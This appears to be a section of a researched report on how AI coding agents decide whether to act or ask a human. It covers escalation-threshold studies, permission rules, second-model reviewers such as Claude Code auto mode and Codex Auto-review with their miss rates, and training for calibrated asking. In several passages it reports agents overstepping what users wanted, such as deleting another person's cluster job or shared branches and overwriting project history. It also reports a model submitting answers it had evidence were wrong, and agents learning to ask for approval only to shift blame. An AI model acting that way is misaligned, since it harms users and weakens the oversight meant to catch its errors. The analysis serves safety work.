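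Injury counts also depend on how harm is defined. In August 2024, four months after the FDA's count of 224 injuries from the app, Tandem Diabetes Care reported 107 confirmed adverse events. The company reported two hospitalisations and counted only confirmed high blood sugar or events that needed medical care, so its lower total doesn't mean the earlier count was wrong.

Device logs could supply better denominators, because they can record how long people use automatic control and how often it ends. The special controls also allow the FDA to require data collection after a device goes on sale, partly to look for rare harms. But a log of glucose readings from a faulty sensor contains the same false values that misled the wearer. Someone has to compare the log with an independent measurement, such as a fingerstick or a hospital blood test, to find that error.

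## How AI agents decide today whether to act or ask

An AI agent's threshold for asking a human is often an unintended by-product of training, unlike a medical device's threshold, which the maker writes down. The only way to find the agent's threshold is therefore to give the model many decisions and count how often it asks. Because of this, companies that deploy agents supplement the model's judgement with fixed permission rules and, increasingly, a second model that reviews what the agent is about to do.

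### Measuring a model's threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on four sets of recorded human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate more highly.

In each test, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, and made a prediction. For a loan, the hint might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers then showed the model its own prediction and asked whether to implement it or escalate it to a person.

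The accuracy in the hint varied from case to case, so the researchers could plot how often each model escalated at each accuracy level. They fitted a straight line to the points and found the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

At this stage, the researchers told the models nothing about costs, so most thresholds weren't right or wrong in themselves. But the cost rule gives the cost ratio at which each threshold would be correct. The last column below shows these ratios, which are this report's own calculations.

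| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in questions, that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

The two thresholds over 100% come from extending the fitted line. Suppose a model escalates 90% of cases at an accuracy of 60%, and 70% of cases at an accuracy of 90%. The line falls 20 points for every 30 points of accuracy, so it reaches 50% only at an impossible accuracy of 120%. Such a model would ask more than half the time even if it were certain to be right, which makes no sense if asking has any downside. The straight line is only a rough summary, though, because several models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased.

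All eight models escalated less when accuracy was higher, but neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold for escalating. The larger Qwen model was 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini to get better predictions would also get an agent that asked much less often.

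The subject of a decision can influence escalation more than the odds do. On a fifth dataset, about whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash, the six models tested escalated 68% to 100% of cases, and the hint made little difference.

### Overconfidence

The researchers also estimated how accurate each model expected to be. They removed the hint and counted escalations again. If a model escalates 40% of loans both without a hint and with one that implies 85% accuracy, they take 85% as its estimate of its own accuracy. This assumes that a model responds to its own confidence the same way it responds to a number in the prompt, which is hard to check.

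By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Their self-estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, while their accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

Averages can hide much larger errors. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80% when it was actually 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loans and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments. A company that checked only the average would get needless questions about loans and too few about comments.

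A model's confidence also didn't predict its threshold. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, at 97%, yet it was one of the two most cautious models. GPT-5-mini was underconfident on most conditions and still had the lowest threshold.

### Telling the model what mistakes cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that implementing a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. They also varied how much reasoning the models could write before answering. The table shows how often each model's choice followed the cost rule.

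| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change alone helped Qwen much. Reasoning made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so it acted too often. GPT-5-mini improved with each change, perhaps because OpenAI's lowest setting still allows some reasoning.

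Even in its best result, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly about one time in eight. The task was easier than real work because the prompt contained both the accuracy and the cost ratio, so the model only had to do a short calculation. An agent at work usually has neither number. The researchers got better results by training a model to do the calculation.

All eight models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and every case had only two possible answers. A coding agent that is unsure can also run a test, make a backup or try a smaller change. The experiment shows how widely thresholds can differ between models, but not where a current frontier model's threshold lies.

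### Guessing when the answer is unknown

More recent evidence concerns a related choice, whether to answer a factual question or admit to not knowing. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a quiz run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, allows models to decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. If a model answers 10 questions wrongly and declines 30, its rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%.

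After the firm revised the quiz in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Leading models released within weeks of each other therefore respond very differently to questions they can't answer.

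A low rate of wrong answers doesn't by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the quiz, at 68%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% of questions wrongly. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 therefore gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones.

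Which model is better depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with asking a person. Suppose a person has to handle every question that a model doesn't answer fully. Fable 5.1 would hand over about 10 questions in 100, and Carbon about 37. Carbon would still be the better choice overall if a wrong answer were more than about one and a half times as bad as asking the person.

Many tests reward guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that when wrong answers carry no penalty, models and the companies that train them have a reason to attempt every question. On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores an average of 0.1 points, compared with zero for "I don't know". This behavior can change quickly, however. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Those figures come from an earlier version of the quiz,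 which included easier questions, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% doesn't necessarily mean that the problem has got worse.

An agent with a search tool can look up many of the facts that a quiz tests, but it may still guess what a user meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the jobs on a shared computer cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job might have been someone else's.

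### Confidence as a trigger for review

The simplest way to apply the cost rule would be to have the agent state its confidence in each action and send every low-confidence action to a person. Small tests on older models suggest that stated confidence helps predict errors in structured question answering but is nearly useless for this in software engineering. One likely reason is that a software change can fail because of a problem in a file the model never opened, which its confidence can't reflect.

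An agent can also be confident about the wrong thing. Another user in Anthropic's account asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are old lines of work on a piece of software. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent could have been 99% sure that the command would work, but p in the cost rule has to be the probability that the user would want the action, which may be much lower.

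The review systems that Anthropic and OpenAI have described assess an action by the damage it could do and whether the user authorised it, rather than by the agent's stated confidence. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before the review so that a persuasive but mistaken explanation can't influence the result. In the terms of the cost rule, both systems give more weight to c_w, the cost of a wrong act, than to the agent's own estimate of p.

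### Fixed permission rules and how people answer them

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are agents that write and run software on a user's computer. Both started with fixed rules about when to ask. Claude Code could read and search files freely, but by default it asked before changing a file or running a command. Codex worked in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it could read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. It asked before doing anything outside the sandbox.

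Rules can also depend on which site the agent is connecting to. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that lets the agent connect to expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Fixed rules are predictable and work even if the model is badly calibrated. But a rule that covers every network connection can't distinguish a routine download from a leak of private data, so the agent has to ask about both. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 720 went outside the sandbox and would have needed a person's approval. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would make 72 requests.

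Users approve nearly all such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate in Claude Code at 97%, and the company's earlier account of auto mode gives 93%. Most requests are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do refuse when they have a real choice to consider, though they may reject many of those plans for being unhelpful rather than unsafe.

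An experiment gives more direct evidence of carelessness. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, a decline that resembles alarm fatigue on hospital wards.

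Fatigue can't explain why so few testers refused the command even at the start. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Some may also not have recognised the danger. Trębacz and colleagues list lack of expertise, along with fatigue, as a reason users approve commands they don't fully understand.

If reviewers are this unreliable, most permission requests aren't worth making. With the penalties used earlier (5 for a question and 100 for an error), the confidence below which an agent should escalate falls from 95% to about 63% when the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors.

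Many users also switch the requests off. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every Python program, and a Python program can do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had also approved all Python commands in advance. As with the MiniMed 670G, asking too often left some people with less protection than asking more selectively might have.

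### Watching instead of approving

A user who stops approving each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for newer users.

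Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions to monitoring them, which is plausible, but experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. Safety doesn't seem to be a major reason for interrupting. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to stop a dangerous action, although some corrections may have done so.

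Monitoring also depends on having time to step in. A user can stop a long test but can't recall an email the agent has already sent. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions that stepping in afterwards could not have undone.

People are also less involved in complex work. Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was.

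### Questions that the model chooses to ask

An agent can also stop when no rule requires it to. In the same research, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table shows the most common reasons it stopped.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
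| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or other access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about one in nine of the agent's stops was to ask for permission. In most of the others, it asked for a preference or a piece of information, which a fixed rule about dangerous commands would never have prompted it to do. Such questions can prevent mistakes that don't harm the computer but leave the user with something useless, such as a well-built program that does the wrong thing.

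Claude asks more often as tasks become more complex, which suggests that its questions are somewhat related to its uncertainty. However, Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask needlessly or at the wrong moments, and Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. The agent that tried to cancel the wrong job also shows the limits of relying on a model to ask. It treated the closest name as good enough, so it saw no reason to ask the user.

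People can intervene less often without the agent's work getting worse. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could account for both changes.

### Review by a second model

A second model can now answer most permission requests in place of the user. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans that August.

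Anthropic describes how auto mode handles each action:

1. Fixed rules let the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without a review.
2. For most other actions, a reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err on the side of blocking.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the reviewer considers the action again, this time with written reasoning.
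4. If it still blocks the action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system hands the decision to the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

An AI agent's edits inside the project don't need a review because programmers can restore earlier versions of their files. For a similar reason, insulin systems give small corrections without asking.

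The second look in step 3 greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The quick decision alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of 52 "overeager" actions from real sessions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the second look reduced the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%. With only 52 overeager actions tested, the true miss rate with the second look could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

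The limit of 20 blocks helps explain why Anthropic accepted that tradeoff. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach the limit after about 235 harmless actions, and the user would have to go back to answering requests. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixes this without causing larger problems elsewhere.

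Auto mode did better on the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline over long sessions. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943. However, these commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, and overeager actions are harder to judge because they often look like reasonable ways to finish the task.

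Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so people doing riskier work may have been more likely to keep manual approval. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

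OpenAI's figures show how much less often automated review interrupts people. Of the 720 actions outside the sandbox, the reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three.

| Method | How often the user has to respond |
|---|---|
| Codex with manual approval | 720 times per 10,000 actions |
| Codex with Auto-review | 3 times per 10,000 actions |
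| Claude Code in auto mode | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session |
| Claude Code's own questions | More often than users interrupt it, which is in 5% to 9% of turns |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the first two, because one turn can contain many actions. A model can ask its own questions under any of these methods. When automated review removes most permission requests, those questions make up more of what the user sees, so it matters more whether the model asks at the right times.

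Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions users would allow, but it is weak evidence of good judgement, because users approve nearly everything. In synthetic tests, which are better evidence of safety, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It doesn't check what the agent does inside the sandbox, so preventing harm there depends on how well someone has set the sandbox's boundary. For the same reason, OpenAI's documentation advises users who get too many routine reviews to adjust the boundary before making the reviewer more permissive.

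Neither company presents automated review as a guarantee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although people caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in its own experiment. The advice makes sense if the reviewer gives such a change the attention that users seem to give a plan, but would achieve little if the change arrived as one more routine request after 50 others.

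## Training an agent to escalate well

To escalate well, an agent has to estimate how likely it is to be right and then weigh that estimate against the downsides of acting and of escalating. Training can improve both abilities, but a method that improves one may not improve the other.

### Fine-tuning on written cost reasoning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used it to teach the cost rule to Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller Qwen model in their tests. Each example gives a case, a hint about how predictable such cases are, and the cost ratio R, which is the cost of a wrong act divided by the cost of asking. The example answer then follows a fixed template:

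1. Read the accuracy from the hint, say 91%.
2. Subtract it from 100% to get the error rate, 9%.
3. Multiply the error rate by R. If R is 20, acting has an expected cost of 1.8 questions.
4. Escalate if the result is more than 1, and otherwise act.

The training data covered hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, with six cost ratios from 2 to 50 and four ways of describing the costs. The researchers kept the film ratings out of training to test whether the skill would carry over, and the trained model chose correctly on every film case. Its lowest score was 98.3%, on hotel bookings with the costs in dollars. Before training, the same model scored 78.8% with the best prompt at a cost ratio of 4.

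The result on films suggests that the model learned a general procedure, but the procedure starts from an accuracy figure that the prompt supplies as a hint. When the researchers removed the hint, the model's own accuracy fell to about 84% on the two datasets they tested. The model still followed the template and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the missing figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

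Even 84% overstates what the model learned. Training had taught it how to use a probability, but not how to estimate one. Suppose the model assumes an accuracy of 80% for every case. At a cost ratio of 2, the threshold is 50%, so the model acts, which is right for almost any case it can predict better than a coin toss. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so it escalates, which is also nearly always right. The made-up estimate causes the most errors when the threshold falls in the middle of the true accuracies. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the model acts on every case, including those it should escalate. Its score at that ratio was between 48% and 68%.

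A model can also learn from a record of its own right and wrong answers to estimate how likely it is to be right. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions four times each, marked the answers, and trained an add-on to predict which were right. The system showed an answer only if its predicted chance of being right was above a required level, either 65% or 85%. On new trivia questions, it answered 30.9% and got 14.5% of those wrong. When a filter used the original model's own confidence instead, adjusted on the same kind of question, the model answered 20.2% and got 23.0% of those wrong.

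The add-on did much worse on a second set of questions, where 43% of the answers it released were wrong and declining every question would have scored better. The estimate transferred less well than the rule for deciding when to answer, so an agent that moves to a new kind of work probably needs to be recalibrated even if it already knows the rule.

### Rewarding useful questions

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. The data company Scale AI used this method to train a model to ask for missing information. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) describe how they built the tasks.

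The researchers took 300 tasks from two existing benchmarks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. In each task they planted three to five "blockers", which are gaps that prevent a correct solution. About 42% are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions. The answer to a blocker can't appear in the agent's files, and it has to be too specific to guess. Reference models could solve at most 5% of the tasks without asking, while at least one model had to solve close to 90% when given all the answers.

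An agent finds most blockers only while doing the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. An agent that notices a problem may still not ask about it. Trinh and colleagues examined 20 database failures in which the same model had pursued the wrong goal or made something up when it could have asked. In eight, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and submitted it anyway.

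To ask a question, the agent uses a tool that plays the part of a knowledgeable colleague. Behind the tool, another language model compares the question with the list of blockers and returns either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines precision (P), the share of questions that target a blocker, with recall (R), here the share of blockers resolved:

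Ask-F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Suppose an agent asks 50 questions, four of which are useful, and resolves four of five blockers. Recall is 80% and precision is 8%, so Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An ordinary average would give the agent a respectable 44%, even though 46 of its 50 questions were not useful.

Ask-F1 is awkward to train on because the agent receives it only once, at the end of a task. The researchers replaced it with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targets a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward equal to the share of blockers found. They trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others.

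*HiL-Bench*, the company's blog post about the work (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), reports that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database queries and 17 on software tasks. The model also completed more tasks, although the reward did not include task completion. Training on database queries alone improved the model's questions on software tasks, and training on software tasks alone improved its questions on database queries.

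Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. The transfer supports this, but a simpler explanation is that the model learned a general habit of asking specific questions, which would raise its reward in both kinds of work because every task contains at least three blockers. The penalty for useless questions is also small. In a task with four blockers, finding another one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward, while a useless question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a blocker, but few users would put up with questions that are useless five times out of six.

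The training set lacks tasks that give the agent all the information it needs, so that it should ask no questions. *CaRT* (2025) teaches this kind of contrast with pairs of nearly identical examples, one with enough information for the model to stop asking and one changed slightly so that it doesn't have enough. Fine-tuning on these pairs, with a written reason for each decision, made information-gathering more efficient and raised success rates in simulated medical diagnosis and mathematics. According to Liu and Gottron, in *Optimal Termination in LLM-Based Decision Support*, software labels the examples automatically, so people don't have to judge when each conversation contains enough information.

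### Deciding while the work is under way

Shaikh treats escalation as an *optimal stopping* problem, which means choosing when to stop a process that becomes easier to judge the longer it runs. A small model starts the task, updates its estimate of its chance of success as it writes, and hands the task to a stronger model if the estimate falls too low.

The update uses odds. A model that succeeds on 60% of tasks starts at odds of 1.5 to 1. Suppose it then gives similar probabilities to several possible next words, and past records show that this uncertainty is twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones. The odds halve to 0.75 to 1, a 43% chance of success. That ratio has to come from labelled records, because neither uncertainty about the next word nor fluent writing reliably shows whether the model is right.

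Shaikh's full threshold adds a term to the version given earlier, for the computation that a handover would save:

threshold = q − c_l/c_w + (steps left × cost per step)/c_w.

In his simulation, the stronger model has a 0.9 chance of being right (q), and the penalties are 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover, and 0.002 for each of 40 steps. The threshold starts at 0.828 and falls to 0.75 as less work remains.

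This rule works badly because it considers only two options, handing over now or finishing alone. The small model's estimate starts at 0.60, below the threshold of 0.828, so it hands over 62% of tasks at the first step. But the system loses almost nothing by taking another step, which may reveal how the attempt is going. Shaikh finds a better schedule by working backwards from the last step, comparing at each point the value of handing over with the value of continuing and deciding later. The new threshold starts at 0.02, rises slowly to 0.08, and jumps to 0.75 at the last step, when no more evidence can arrive. With this schedule, the simulated system got 96.0% of tasks right and handed over 40% of them, compared with 93.4% and 68% under the simple rule.

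The shape of the schedule depends on the penalties. When the penalty for each step is ten times as large, the threshold stays near 1 for the first half of the task, so it is best to hand over immediately. Waiting does little harm here only because each step just produces text. An agent whose next step would send an email or delete a file has to decide whether to escalate before taking that step.

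No schedule can make up for a badly calibrated estimate. Shaikh proves that, at the simple rule's threshold, the avoidable loss is at most the average error in the estimate multiplied by the loss from a wrong answer. If the estimate is off by 0.05 on average and a wrong answer has a loss of 100, the avoidable loss is at most 5 per decision. Failed attempts that look successful do the most damage. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing attempts look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the system handed over 37% of tasks instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

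The test on real models was small, with 257 programming tasks and one pair of models. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone, the larger solved 80.9%, and the pair solved 74.7% with handovers. The smaller model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the two models together generated about as much text as the smaller one would have alone. But the larger model has nearly five times as many parameters, so the pair needed more computation than the amount of text suggests. Shaikh used a constant threshold of 0.5 in this test, which leaves the time-varying schedule untested outside the simulation. Handing over to a person would take more resources than handing over to a model, so the threshold would be lower.

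### When graders miss mistakes

A reward can penalise only the mistakes that somebody notices. The following example is original arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose a wrong act has a loss of 20, asking has a loss of 1, and p is the probability that the act is right. The agent should then act alone only when p is above 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If graders notice only a quarter of wrong acts, the expected penalty for acting is 0.25 × 20 × (1 − p) = 5(1 − p). This equals the loss from asking when p is 0.80, so training teaches the agent to act alone whenever p is above 0.80. At p = 0.85, the expected loss from acting is 3, three times the loss from asking, but the expected penalty in training is only 0.75.

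The reward may also leave out part of the cost of asking, which pushes the threshold the other way.

| Share of wrong acts that graders notice | Share of the cost of asking that the reward includes | Threshold that training teaches |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.95 |
| Half | All | 0.90 |
| A quarter | All | 0.80 |
| A tenth | All | 0.50 |
| All | A fifth | 0.99 |
| All | None | 1.00 |
| A quarter | A quarter | 0.95 |

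In the last row, the two errors cancel out, but nobody should count on that.

If graders notice a quarter of wrong acts, quadrupling the penalty to 80 corrects for the ones they miss only if they are equally likely to notice every kind of mistake. Suppose they notice half of the mistakes that crash a program and a twentieth of those that quietly corrupt data. With a penalty of 80, training teaches a threshold of 0.975 for the first kind and 0.75 for the second, so the agent asks too rarely when it risks making the mistakes that are hardest to find.

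A better remedy is to check a random tenth of the agent's acts thoroughly and penalise only the mistakes found there, at 200 each. The expected penalty is then correct for every kind of mistake that a thorough check can detect. However, the training signal is noisier, because nine in ten mistakes go unpunished and the rest count tenfold.

Lucky guesses distort training in a similar way when a method trains a model on its own most successful attempts. If an agent guesses on ten tasks and is right on three, the method keeps those three as examples of good behaviour and discards the seven failures. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) reduces this problem by first identifying which sequences of actions, such as searching and then answering, reliably lead to good rewards, and then choosing the best attempts that follow those sequences.

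A good average reward can also hide an agent's failure to ask necessary questions. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) trained agents to work out which object a user meant. In one reinforcement learning run, the agent stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice dialogues. By the end, it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed two or three, yet its average reward was 0.881. A method that learned to keep asking while more than one object was possible earned 0.940.

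### Asking to avoid blame

If an agent is penalised for mistakes but not for questions, it does best by asking about everything. *SpeakRL* (2025), which trains agents to ask clarifying questions, acknowledges that its reward doesn't penalise unnecessary questions and could encourage long or repetitive ones.

Rewarding only informative questions has limits. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a reward for the information a question brings in. *InfoPO* (2026) also rewards information, but warns that an agent might earn the reward with broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?" A long reply to such a question can change what the agent does next without supplying the fact it needs.

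The obvious remedy is to penalise questions. *LHAW* (2026) flags questions that repeat earlier ones, ask for something the task already states, or bring too little improvement for their number. The first two kinds are plainly wasteful. But training should not add a penalty whenever an answer changes nothing. With the values above and p at 0.90, acting has an expected loss of 2 and asking a loss of 1, so the agent should ask, even though nine answers in ten will confirm its plan. An extra penalty of 2 for each confirmation would lower the threshold for acting without asking from 0.95 to 0.86, so the agent would act instead. A fixed penalty for every question, set to the value of the person's time, does not have this effect.

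Agents can also learn to ask for approval to pass on responsibility. If the reward ignores any mistake that a user has approved, asking fully protects the agent from penalties for mistakes, so it will ask whenever p is below 0.95. But with reviewers as unreliable as the paid testers of Claude Code, asking is worthwhile only when p is below about 0.63. When p is between those two values, the agent would interrupt people for approvals that prevent very little harm. Penalizing the agent for a mistake whether or not somebody approved it removes the incentive.

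### Training the estimate and setting the threshold later

Even a reward with the right penalties can produce an agent that never acts. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied a common reward for question answering: 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining, and a penalty of λ for a wrong answer. With this reward, declining scores better on average when the chance of being right is below λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.95 when λ is 19.

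Researchers trained a small model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 100% to less than 1%. When they forced it to respond, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the ability to answer correctly.

The hard questions had made the model less willing to answer any question, including easy ones. Once it almost never answered, it almost never earned the reward that would have taught it to answer. Training of this kind usually includes a second penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but the effect of that penalty faded at the same point. Meanwhile, the average reward rose from below zero towards zero, so the model appeared to be improving. A larger model collapsed in the same way and recovered only after more than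 6,000 steps. An agent that reliably earns zero reward for escalating could plausibly collapse in a similar way, escalating almost every time.

Reinforcement learning often compares several responses to the same question. Terven and colleagues point out that if the model answers every time, changing their error penalty shifts all the rewards equally and leaves the comparison unchanged. The penalty therefore can't teach the model to decline until it has declined at least occasionally. Their 12 reinforcement learning runs were inconclusive.

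Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, then applying the threshold only when the model is in use. The training penalises the squared gap between the reported confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model that is right 70% of the time, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while reporting 100% gives 0.30. The average penalty is lowest when the reported confidence matches how often the model is right. The model also needs a separate reward for right answers, or it could avoid any penalty by deliberately answering wrongly with 0% confidence.

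With this method, the share of questions that the small model answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers measured confidence from the model's internal activity, so the result may not hold for confidence expressed in words. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a wider family of rewards that a model can't exploit by misreporting its confidence. A designer can choose one that gives more weight to the thresholds that matter most.

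Keeping the estimate separate from the threshold also makes it easier to adjust when the stakes change. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) explains that a fixed penalty builds a single threshold into the model, and instead trains the model to follow whatever threshold the user requests. Shaikh prefers to leave the threshold outside the model, so that a change in the stakes requires only a new calculation. Either way, a company could set a different threshold for each kind of action without training separate models.

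### Simulated patients and simulated users

An agent that learns from its mistakes needs a safe place to make them. Developers of insulin systems use simulated patients for this. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, in 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padua as a substitute for animal trials of insulin controllers. It has 300 virtual patients, 100 each of adults, adolescents and children, and reproduces sensor and pump errors. *Diabetes Technology* reports that the simulator can run a day of treatment in under two seconds. Researchers can also simulate rare and dangerous events, and *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists lost sensor data, large calibration errors, communication failures and meals that the wearer didn't enter.

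Training environments for agents could use a similar variety of people and faults. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench is always available, replies at once and has the correct answer to every blocker. An agent trained only with that colleague doesn't learn when to ask a supervisor who is slow or often wrong. More realistic simulated users would include some who reply hours later, some who are mistaken and some who approve everything. Developers could base the proportion of each type on records of real users. They could also make tools fail or return outdated files.

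But simulators leave things out. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* notes that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the diabetes simulator ignored changes in insulin sensitivity during the day, so a meal had the same effect at breakfast as at dinner. A 2017 version corrected this. In *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*, FDA scientists Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues (2019) caution that evidence from a simulation is only as useful as the patient model is credible. *Diabetes Technology* warns that success in simulation doesn't guarantee success in patients, although failure can rule out a bad design.

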